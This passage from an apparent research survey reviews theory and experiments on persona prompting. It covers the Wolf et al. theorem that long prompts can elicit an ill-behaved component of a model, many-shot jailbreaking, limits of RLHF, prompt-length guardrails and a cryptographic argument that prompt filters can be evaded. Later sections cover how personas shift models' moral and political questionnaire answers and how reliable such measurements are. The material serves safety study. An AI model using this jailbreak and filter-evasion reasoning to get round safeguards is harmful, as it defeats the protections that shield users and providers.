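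Most persona prompts, however, tell the model to play a character, whereas the prompts in the proof consist of text the character would write. The proof's prompts are closer to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with example exchanges in which the assistant misbehaves. An adversarial string would fit the formula only if P₋ were much more likely than P₊ to produce it, and ill-behaved speakers have no obvious reason to write gibberish. The experiments on attention offer a more direct explanation of how such strings work.

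In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the Bayesian calculation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as someone with a particular outlook, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. As the number of examples increased, the probability of answering in character rose slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off. Activation steering shifted this curve as if it had changed the character's starting weight.

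The formula adds the effects of the examples and the steering to the starting log-odds. It predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that a prompt can act like accumulating evidence for a character. But the model gave only one-word answers about personality, and agreeing with a ruthless statement is much easier than producing a usable harmful answer.

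### Do real models fit the mixture?

One can split any probability distribution into two components, so the mixture alone is a weak assumption. It is a much stronger assumption that one component keeps a fixed positive weight and stays ill-behaved after every prompt, including one that asks for an apology. Real sources of text are rarely that consistent. For example, an abusive forum also contains apologies, and villains in novels sometimes reform.

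A model can also give every bad sentence some probability and still fall outside the theorem. Suppose the model gives each successive bad sentence half the probability that P₋ would. After 20 sentences, the text is about a million times less probable under the model than under P₋, and after 40, about a trillion times. For the model to be a mixture, P(s) must be at least α × P₋(s) for every text, however long, so no positive α is small enough.

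Wolf and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in Llama 2 13B Chat. Because nobody can extract the components of a real model, they fine-tuned a copy on statements showing a bad behavior and used it in place of P₋. They then prompted the original model with text from this copy and judged the first sentence of each response. The behaviors concerned agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, so the experiment did not test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

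For agreeableness, the estimates of α and β implied that the model's responses would change after about three sentences, and they did turn bad at about that length. The responses also fell into two distinct groups, some showing the bad behavior and others trying to avoid it, as one would expect from a mixture. But this was more a consistency check than an independent prediction, because the estimates came from the same model's reaction to the same kind of text.

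Another copy, trained on statements with a different layout, produced text that the chat model resisted. The researchers used this case to estimate β, with the chat model standing in for P₊, and found that each sentence added about 20 units of log-evidence. If that continued for five sentences, the copy's weight as a component of the chat model could be at most about 10⁻⁴³. The chat model therefore behaved like a mixture containing one ill-behaved copy but not the other, although both copies displayed the same behavior and differed only in the layout of their text.

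As further support, Wolf and colleagues report that a simple classifier could separate good from bad statements using the internal states of LLaMA models, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviors. This shows that the models represent the difference, but concluding that their output probabilities are a sum of two components requires additional assumptions. Lu and colleagues also found many characters at intermediate distances from the Assistant in the persona space they measured, so dividing personas into two groups is at best a simplification.

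### What post-training changes

If post-training only lowers α, the theorem's pessimism is largely justified. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) examined this by training small models on artificial text from five known random processes, then training them further on only one. Moderate further training sharply lowered the starting weights of the other four but left what the models had learned about them intact, so examples in the prompt could bring those processes back. Larger models needed more training before the weights shifted. Heavier training also changed the models' predictions for the suppressed processes, so further training can do more than lower the starting weights.

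Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but not how readily the model picked it up from examples. This agrees with the mixture account, but a good fit is weak evidence for that account. On the artificial data, three formulas with no components matched the full curves about as well as the Bayesian formula, which did better only at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

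Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, because their estimate of β was about five times higher for Llama 2 13B Chat than for its base version. The results for Llama 3.1 don't obviously support this conjecture, but the two studies used different models and measured different quantities.

### Finding the prompt

The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but it constructs the prompt by sampling from P₋, which nobody can access in a real model. The Llama 2 experiment shows that a fine-tuned copy of the model can sometimes stand in for P₋ at a modest cost. Making the copy requires the model's parameters, and the experiment did not test whether the copy's text would also work on a closed model. Another theorem shows that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ work as prompts if the log-evidence does not vary too much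 between texts. Suitable prompts are therefore easy to find once someone has a good substitute for P₋, but the theorem gives no method for finding that substitute.

### Limits on prompt length

Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign. However, developers cannot use their formula to set the limit, because it gives a length that is sufficient, and a shorter prompt may also work. To set a safe limit, they would need to know the most evidence that any one sentence could supply. If no sentence could add more than one unit, a prompt of 20 sentences could not bring a component with a weight of one in a billion to even odds. If each sentence could add five units, five sentences would be enough.

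Training also can't easily make the necessary prompt too long to use. At one unit per sentence, α would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴ for even odds to require 1,000 sentences, and many current models accept much longer prompts.

Length matters more if later sentences add less evidence than earlier ones, as Bigelow and colleagues found for their example exchanges. Suppose the total evidence after n sentences is √n. Even odds then require about 190 sentences for a component with a weight of one in a million and 430 for one in a billion. The theorem still holds in this case because the total grows without limit, but it fails if the total levels off. If the first sentence adds five units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the evidence never exceeds ten units, and a component with a weight of one in a million stays rare however long the prompt is.

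A system prompt and the model's own refusals also increase the necessary length, because both are text that favours P₊. Using the estimates for agreeableness, each sentence of well-behaved text adds about 1.5 sentences to the guaranteed length, plus a smaller allowance for chance variation. This may explain why a model that has refused once can be harder to misalign later in the same conversation. In the experiment, though, Llama's default system prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

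### A later theorem

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions in *Mission Impossible*. They consider longer texts instead of single sentences, and they don't need to assume a mixture. They divide a prompt into a concept (what the request is about) and a query (the wording around it). An attacker may change only the query, much as a role-play wrapper leaves the request in place. The attack counts as successful if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold. At a threshold of 1%, the attacker would need about 100 tries on average to get one harmful answer.

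The theorem gives a minimum probability that a successful query exists. This minimum rises with the distance an attacker can move the model's answer probabilities, and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. The conclusion therefore depends largely on assuming that an attacker can move the probabilities a given distance towards harm. Only experiments can establish how far real prompts move a particular model's probabilities.

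Su, Kempe and Ullrich also explain why harmful answers remain possible after RLHF. Because RLHF penalizes departures from the earlier model, it can make an answer extremely improbable but cannot bring its probability to exactly zero. Changing this penalty for harmful prompts lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 42.00% to 36.95%, so most of the vulnerability remained. Their argument makes it more plausible that harmful answers persist, but it doesn't establish that these answers form the kind of component that Wolf and colleagues require.

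### Why filters need a separate argument

Both theorems concern what a model writes, and a provider can still stop the user from receiving it. Wolf and colleagues consider one check on answers, in which a scorer chooses the best of n. This adds only log(n)/β to the guaranteed length, or about seven sentences for 1,000 answers when β is one unit per sentence. Unlike this scorer, which must return an answer even when all n are bad, a filter can return nothing. The probability that a harmful answer reaches the user could therefore be zero even though the model would write it.

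To be effective, the theorem's prompts must be far more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and a filter could even use that difference to detect them. In the LLaMA experiments, comparing the probabilities that a well-behaved and an ill-behaved copy of the model gave to a statement typically classified it with over 95% accuracy. An attacker could respond by disguising the prompt, and the theorem doesn't show whether this would work.

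*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) addresses that question with cryptography. Its theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that nobody can recover without a set amount of computing time. If such puzzles exist, then for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. The paper concludes more broadly that filtering harmful inputs without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle. However, the theorem shows only that some models have this weakness, and it leaves open the possibility of a prompt filter that uses as much computing time as the model.

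## How far do personas move a model's moral and political answers?

A model's expressed values can change by degrees, unlike its choice to refuse a request or help with it. Researchers mostly measure these changes with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. They ask a model the same questions with and without a persona, and a consistent difference in the answers shows that the persona had an effect. To find out whether the model answers like the people it portrays, researchers also need answers from those people.

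### Three questionnaires

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), from moral psychology, has 30 questions, each answered with a rating from 0 to 5. Half ask how relevant a consideration is when deciding what is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. The other half ask how far the respondent agrees with a moral statement. Six questions belong to each of five "foundations": care (avoiding harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. A foundation's score is the average of its six ratings. A later version, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements and replaces fairness with equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute).

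In the World Values Survey, interviewers ask people in many countries about religion, work, politics, migration, trust in institutions and other topics. They repeat the survey in waves. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and has 290 questions, with answers that range from yes or no to ten-point scales. The survey has no overall score. Researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in a given country.

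The Political Compass Test is a public online quiz with 62 propositions about the economy, religion, personal values and other subjects. Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each proposition, and cannot choose a neutral answer. The test converts the answers into two coordinates, giving some propositions more weight than others. One axis runs from the economic left (−10) to the right (+10), and the other from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

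A model's answers to moral and political questions can depend on how the questions are worded, and they may not match what the model does elsewhere.

### Variation between and within personas

A model's answers may vary from one persona to another, and a persona may also make them more or less consistent when the same question is repeated. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured both effects in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to 15 models, each playing 100 personas from an existing collection. Each model answered every question ten times per persona, with one question per request, for a total of 30,000 requests.

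They call the variation in answers between personas moral susceptibility. Moral robustness is the consistency of answers within a persona. The invented ratings below show how the two differ when two models answer one question about loyalty three times in each of three roles. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far ratings typically lie from their average.

| Persona | Model A: ratings | Mean | SD | Model B: ratings | Mean | SD |
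|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nurse | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Artist | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |

For one question, susceptibility is the standard deviation of the persona means. Model A's means are 5, 3 and 1, which gives √((2² + 0² + 2²) / 3), or 1.63. Model B's means are closer together and give 0.82. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation within a persona, so it is 1 / (1/3) = 3 for Model A and 1 for Model B. For a whole questionnaire, both calculations average over all the questions. Model A is therefore more susceptible and also more robust. This is possible because robustness measures how consistently a model answers within each persona, not whether it keeps to a moral position, so a model that played a cruel character in exactly the same way every time would score very highly.

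The real results differed greatly between model families in robustness but much less in susceptibility:

| Family | Models tested | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92.0–107.7 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10.0–27.7 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 9.8–14.5 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as Grok 4, but the absolute difference was small. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average standard deviation of ratings within a persona was less than 0.01 points for Claude and about 0.3 points for Grok. Even the least robust model usually gave the same rating or one close to it.

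The values also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. If zₙ is the model's raw score for the rating n, the probability of that rating at temperature T is

P(n) = exp(zₙ / T) / Σ exp(zₘ / T), summed over all six ratings m

Lowering the temperature can raise a model's robustness without changing its underlying scores. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a rating of 3 with 60% probability and a 4 with 40%, so the 3 is 1.5 times as likely. At 0.1, the temperature in the study, the 3 is 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times as likely, and the model gives it about 98% of the time. Its robustness on this question rises from 2.0 to 7.7. The ranking of models is therefore more informative than the numbers. Costa and colleagues calculated both measures for five OpenAI models over a range of temperatures, and the order of robustness did not change.

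Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size had no systematic effect. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training. Because susceptibility varied so little, they attribute it mainly to pretraining, in which most developers use similar text. Both inferences are indirect. Companies differ in pretraining as well as post-training. A direct test would compare base models with their post-trained versions.

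The evidence that model family doesn't affect susceptibility is also weak. Family accounted for 54% of the variation, which was not statistically significant. With only 15 models in six families, chance alone would produce about 36% on average, so the data are compatible with a moderate family effect or none.

The effect of model size is similarly uncertain. An earlier abstract of *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* reported that larger models were clearly more susceptible. In the revised analysis, each step up in size within a series raised susceptibility by 0.056 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was more susceptible than its Lite version, but Grok 4 was less susceptible than Grok 4 Fast.

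### Values that most personas barely change

Averages over all 30 questions hide large differences between moral foundations. Costa and colleagues picked out three personas that caused especially large changes. One of them raised the average authority score across models from 2.55 without a persona to 4.58 and the purity score from 1.95 to 4.40, but the care score rose only from 4.11 to 4.20.

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, had already found that care and fairness were unusually hard to change. Their method, "role-play at scale", gives a model hundreds of personas and looks for what the answers have in common. A program built each persona by randomly choosing an age, sex, income, religion, occupation, country and other attributes. One was a divorced 33-year-old Muslim farm owner, born in Macau and living in Italy. Seven models,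 including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered the MFQ and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values.

On average, about 60% of the answers to a question fell on a single option out of six, whichever persona was answering. To compare foundations, the researchers calculated an inertia index:

inertia = 1 − H / log₂ 6

Here H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread over the six options. Inertia is 1 if every persona chooses the same option and 0 if the answers spread evenly over all six. An even split between two options gives 1 − 1/2.585, or 0.61. The researchers also measured steerability, the distance between the distributions of answers with and without personas, which is 0 if the two are identical. The table gives averages over the seven models.

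| Foundation | Inertia | Steerability | Answers in the two commonest adjacent options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 61.9% |

Care and fairness had the highest inertia and lowest steerability in all seven models, with answers skewed towards avoiding harm. For example, more than 90% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o expressed strong agreement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do.

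Some persona attributes strongly affected other values. In a smaller analysis of three models, the average score for tradition rose from 2.48 for personas with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, the Schwartz value closest to care and fairness, and the persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply be reproducing a stereotype of Orthodox Christians as traditional.

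They also treat it as evidence of inertia that the models' average answers correlated at about 0.99 across three separate sets of 200 personas. But this shows only that 200 random personas are enough for a stable average. Individual personas could still change the answers a lot, just as single dice rolls vary while the average of 200 rolls is stable. The inertia index and the steerability measure are better evidence.

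These results can be consistent with those of Costa and colleagues, who found that every model's moral ratings changed with the persona. Susceptibility measures the spread of the answers, while Lee and colleagues mainly studied their skew. For example, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 from three personas have a standard deviation of 0.82, a typical value in the susceptibility study, but all three are above the middle of the scale.

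Costa and colleagues' detailed results agree. In all 15 models, susceptibility was lower for fairness than overall, and in 13 it was also lower for care. Some of this may be a ceiling effect. Without a persona, the models averaged 4.11 for care and 4.41 for fairness, so a persona could hardly raise them.

The personas in the inertia study also gave the models little reason to reject care or fairness. Someone's age, income and country are weak evidence of whether they are kind, and people with very different backgrounds may also agree that cruelty is wrong. Lee and colleagues tested no jailbreaks or other adversarial prompts, but when Deshpande and colleagues told ChatGPT to be "a bad person", its remarks became far more toxic. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues used six kinds of prompt designed to transform a model's values and concluded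 that the ranking of its values is not stable. Inertia therefore seems to describe how models respond to weak or indirect cues, and does not show that their values are fixed.

### Movement towards the people portrayed

Susceptibility, inertia and steerability all compare a model's answers with other answers from the same model. A model could score high on susceptibility because it exaggerates the differences between groups, or low because the groups really are alike. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models' answers with those of people who took the World Values Survey.

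They chose 101 questions that made sense in any country and used 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico, which they call slices. They gave the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in four ways:

- Language only: the question in the local language, with no country named.
- User's country: the user mentions being from the country.
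- Persona: the model must answer as if it were from the country.
- Forecast: the model must predict how someone from the country would answer.

With one response for each combination of model, framing, question and slice, this gave 21,008 responses.

The baseline was each model's answer to the English question with no country named. For questions with ordered answers, the researchers placed the options evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the average distance between the model's answer and the answers people gave. They then used two measures:

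shift = distance between the new answer and the baseline answer

alignment = baseline answer's distance from the people − new answer's distance from the people

Suppose a question has four options, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and people in a country split evenly between the two middle ones. The model's baseline answer is 0, which is an average distance of 0.5 from the people's answers. If a persona moves the model's answer to 1, the shift is 1, the largest possible, but the distance is still 0.5 and the alignment is 0. If the persona moves it to 1/3 instead, the shift is only 0.33, but the distance falls to 0.17 and the alignment is 0.33. The distance cannot reach zero because the people disagree, so no single answer can match them all.

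| Model | Persona: shift | Persona: alignment | Forecast: shift | Forecast: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

The persona changed all four models' answers by about 0.2, but most of this change did not bring them closer to the answers of the people portrayed. GPT-5.4's persona answers closed about 9% of the original distance, and its forecasts closed about 21%. Forecasts also did better than personas for Gemini and Qwen, but not for Claude. Mentioning the user's country had a weaker effect, with an alignment between −0.007 and 0.038. Asking in the local language also changed answers, but it moved them slightly away from those of the language's speakers for every model except Gemini.

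Some of these differences are small and could be due to chance, since each question got only one response, but the pattern across slices makes that less likely. Forecasts beat personas in all 13 slices for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen, but in only seven for Claude. Gemini's two scores are harder to compare because they cover somewhat different questions. It gave usable answers to 86.1% of the questions as a persona but only 79.0% as a forecaster.

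Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that asking for a forecast changes the task. A persona prompt may produce the model's usual answer adjusted for the country, while a forecast prompt asks directly for what the model has learned about people there. They did not test this explanation. Their persona was only one sentence long, so the comparison does not show how well a detailed character would perform. Every prompt, including the forecasts, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure, which may have made the forecasts less accurate.

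The gains were largest where a country differs from English-speaking countries in well-known ways. Three models did best on Jordan, and results were also good for Egypt, India and China. Forecasts improved most on questions about religion. Every model did worst on Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for all three moved further from people's actual answers. Trust in institutions was difficult to predict almost everywhere. GPT-5.4, for instance, overestimated Indians' trust in their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

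The models may therefore be relying on broad contrasts that are common in their training text. Relying on them can improve the average but still produce a stereotype, because one answer per country leaves out the disagreements within it. Jais, a small Arabic model made for the region, did not solve the problem. Its alignment was −0.022 when forecasting for the three Arabic-speaking countries, while the four larger models scored between 0.036 and 0.121.

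### Chinese and American personas

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether Chinese models answer more like Chinese people, as they should if a model's values come mainly from its developer's country. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are justifiable. The models answered in English and in Chinese, as a Chinese person, as an American and with no assigned nationality, 20 times in each condition. The human comparison data came from about 1,000 people for the MFQ-2 and about 5,000 for the World Values Survey.

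The researchers removed each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's adjusted ratings and each person's. All 20 models answered the MFQ-2 more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. The same was true on the World Values Survey for every model whose answers were complete enough to compare. On average, similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.18 on the MFQ-2 and 0.30 on the World Values Survey.

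Personas reduced this gap only slightly. A persona that matched a participant's nationality raised similarity by 0.014 on the MFQ-2 and 0.038 on the World Values Survey. Matching the language raised it by 0.017 and 0.042. A Chinese persona also made a model less similar to Americans, so replacing an American persona with a Chinese one narrowed the gap by roughly twice the persona figures, but most of the gap remained.

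On the MFQ-2, the gap came mainly from care. Americans and the models rated it higher than any other dimension, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. This fits the inertia that Lee and colleagues found, but the human comparison here also shows that the models' high care ratings are a poor match for at least one large population. On the World Values Survey, four items contributed most to the gap. The models and the American participants found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable.

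Haslett and colleagues suggest that the large share of English text online and training for harmlessness both contribute to the models' lean towards American answers, though they could not inspect the training data. They also note that on the MFQ-2, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, which shows how much people within one country can differ. But every model leaned much more strongly towards American answers.

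National personas also affected whether some models answered at all. Without one, Claude Opus 4, Ernie 4.5 and GPT-4o refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. They answered when the prompt gave them a nationality, but the persona had only a small effect on the values their answers expressed.

### From moral values to political positions

Nationality is an indirect cue to someone's values. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) specified values directly. The prompt described a respondent's answers to a moral questionnaire, all endorsing or all rejecting one value, and the model then took the Political Compass Test. The values were the five moral foundations and two ethical theories, utilitarianism (which judges actions by their total benefit) and deontology (which judges them by duties and rules).

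The researchers tested 12 models, from small open models to GPT-5.2, in several framings. In one, the moral answers were the model's own, and the model gave its own political opinions. In another, the moral answers belonged to someone else, and the model predicted that person's political answers. In the most elaborate, the model played a political strategist choosing the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with those values. The table shows the average difference between endorsing a value and rejecting it. Positive numbers mean movement to the economic right or towards authoritarianism.

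| Value | Own opinion: economic | Own opinion: social | Strategist: economic | Strategist: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.39 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −8.44 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.91 | 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 3.64 | 9.28 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 1.15 | 7.09 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | −1.47 | −1.65 |

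Each axis is 20 points long, so these are large changes. Telling models to endorse authority rather than reject it moved their own opinions by about a third of the social axis. Telling them to accept care and fairness rather than reject them outright moved their economic opinions by around six points, although random demographic personas had barely changed these two values. These figures compare two opposite instructions, so they do not show how far either one moved a model from its usual position.

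The directions match research on people, in which care and fairness tend to go with left-wing and libertarian views, and authority and purity with conservative ones. To check the results for the ethical theories, Yuan and colleagues gave 100 people the same material and, for each theory, compared 30 who mostly endorsed it with 30 who mostly rejected it. Those who endorsed utilitarianism were 0.77 points further to the economic right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who rejected it. The models' own opinions moved by 2.35 and 1.95 points, and the strategist's answers by 3.50 and 4.60, which made the strategist's economic shift more than four times the human difference.

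That comparison is not entirely fair, because the models received a profile that endorsed or rejected every item, while most people gave mixed answers. The strategist also had a different task, since the answer most likely to please a voter may be more extreme than the voter's own. But the results show why a larger shift is not necessarily a better portrayal. The five moral foundations produced some of the largest shifts, and the study reports no matching human groups for them.

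The results for deontology are the least reliable. The models often moved in different directions, and the average social shift changed sign when a short description of the value replaced the questionnaire answers. GPT-4o rated how well the models' stated reasons drew on the assigned value, giving about 2 out of 5 for deontology and about 4.4 for care. The profile may not have conveyed deontology to the models.

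Size had an uneven effect here too. Among four versions of Qwen2.5, the one with 32 billion parameters gave strong answers and changed its stance most often. The smallest, with 7 billion, did both least often, and the largest, with 72 billion, usually fell in between.

### Naming values in the prompt

Someone who wants a model to express particular values can simply name them. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, measured the effect in ordinary conversation. They took 1,000 dialogues and asked a 13-billion-parameter model for a short reply, either with no further instruction or with an instruction to align the reply with one of Schwartz's ten basic values. A classifier checked for the value before and after the reply. For each value, the score is

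score = gained + kept − lost − 0.5 × absent throughout

The terms count dialogues in which the value appeared with the reply, stayed, disappeared or never appeared. The score, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged over the ten values, rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the prompt named the value. The score for self-direction rose most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Abbo and Belpaeme also used an "uncensored" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, so that alignment training would not interfere. The result therefore shows that a plain instruction can change the values in a model's replies, but it is little evidence of how far one would move a model with normal post-training.

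Real people hold many values at once, and only some of them matter for a given question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses questionnaire answers from 152 people, chosen for variety from a representative sample of 959 Americans. Each person's profile scores 19 values relative to that person's average. When someone asks for advice, a language model rates how relevant each value is (0, 0.5 or 1), and the program multiplies this rating by the person's score for that value.

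Suppose a user asks whether to leave a family business to travel, and their scores are 1.2 for security, 0.8 for tradition and −0.9 for hedonism. If the relevance ratings for those values are 0.5, 1 and 1, multiplying each score by its rating gives 0.6, 0.8 and −0.9. The prompt then includes an instruction to give advice that reflects tradition and security and gives less weight to hedonism.

Across 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict, this selective prompt matched people's priorities better than either a prompt with their age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation or one with their complete value profile. More information about a person therefore did not by itself bring the answers closer to that person's values. Combining the selective prompt with further training worked best. Values concerned with self-interest, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer towards.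 Language models wrote the scenarios and labelled the values in them, and all the profiles came from the United States, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for real requests or in other countries.

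## How reliable are these measurements of a model's values?

A questionnaire is informative about a person if the answers stay much the same when the options are reordered and have some connection with what the person does. Researchers cannot assume that either is true of a language model.

### Wording, option order and labels

Röttger and colleagues drew attention to both problems in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). One of their findings, as Oh and Demberg summarise it in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), is that a model may answer differently when a user asks whether it supports a policy than when the user asks how to handle an imagined situation. Röttger and colleagues also let models answer freely, since people seldom ask a chatbot for its opinion through a multiple-choice survey.

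Oh and Demberg showed that much smaller changes could overturn a published result. They repeated an experiment by Takemoto that gave models dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes fail. The model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", each of which spares one group and kills another. Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B Chat almost exactly. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, and its preferences often reversed.

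Takemoto's program had also distributed the groups unevenly between the two labels. Suppose a model always answers "Case 1", and Case 1 spares the younger group in 60% of the dilemmas. The model will appear to favour the young even though age did not affect its answers. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions and seemed to choose at random. But accuracy stayed high across formats in scenarios where values did not conflict, so the format may matter most where a model has no strong preference.

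The models in that study are old. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers to surveys are especially unstable by comparing survey questions with factual ones on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The surveys were the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and the ValueBench collection. They changed each prompt in seven ways that preserved the task, and set the temperature to 0 to remove random variation.

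Consistency is the share of versions that produce the most common answer. If seven of ten versions produce "agree" and three produce "disagree", the consistency is 0.7. The table shows averages over the four model families.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
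| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Survey answers were less consistent than factual answers after every kind of change, but the difference was tiny for synonyms and much larger for layout and option order. Unlike factual questions, survey questions have no correct answer that can keep the model on one option. Kamal and colleagues suggest a model may treat incidental features of the prompt as evidence about how to respond.

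The figure for option order is less certain than the others. When the researchers shuffled the options, they kept track of the correct answer, but survey questions don't have one. If they compared the letters chosen instead of the content behind them, a model that kept the same opinion would look inconsistent. Excluding option order, average consistency is about 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for surveys, so a smaller gap remains. The measure also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a complete reversal.

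No model was equally stable under every change. For example, reordering the options changed Qwen's answers less than it changed the other models' answers, but still more than rewording did. A researcher therefore cannot use one robustness score to decide how far to trust a model's answers.

### When the opinion is known

An outside observer cannot tell which format, if any, brings out a model's real opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an advantage in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* because they had trained the opinions into their models. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% across training sets.

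They scored a model's leaning as

agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match each group's majority. A model that gives 60 Democratic answers, 20 Republican ones and 20 that match neither majority has a score of 60/80, or 0.75, for the Democrats. As the share of Democratic answers in training rises, the score should rise too. If it stops doing so when the format changes, the format has hidden a leaning that the researchers know they put there.

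Asking a model which statement was closer to its own view had little effect, as did telling it that there was no right answer. Changing the option labels from numbers to letters had a larger effect, narrowing the range of agreement scores by 0.04 to 0.19 in models with only supervised fine-tuning and by 0.31 to 0.60 in models with certain kinds of further training. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the apparent leaning, so a model trained mostly on Democratic answers could seem to agree more with Republicans.

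The likely reason is that the training prompts always numbered the options, which often ran in order from one end of a scale to the other. The models had partly learned to prefer certain numbers, and reversing the options attached those numbers to the opposite opinions.

Liu and colleagues gave the same five templates to three instruction-tuned models without this extra training. On average, answers under the reversed order differed from those under another template on 47% to 51% of the questions. The reversed order stood out in all three models, but letters did not consistently stand out. The published averages imply that answers also differed on roughly 26% to 35% of the questions between any two templates that kept the original order. The questions are meant to divide the public, so answers to them may be less stable than answers to an ordinary survey.

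### Comparing a persona with the background

Variation of this size can make a persona look effective when it is not. Suppose a researcher measures how much a model values authority, on a scale from 0 to 5, using four versions of a questionnaire that differ only in layout and option order. The scores below are invented.

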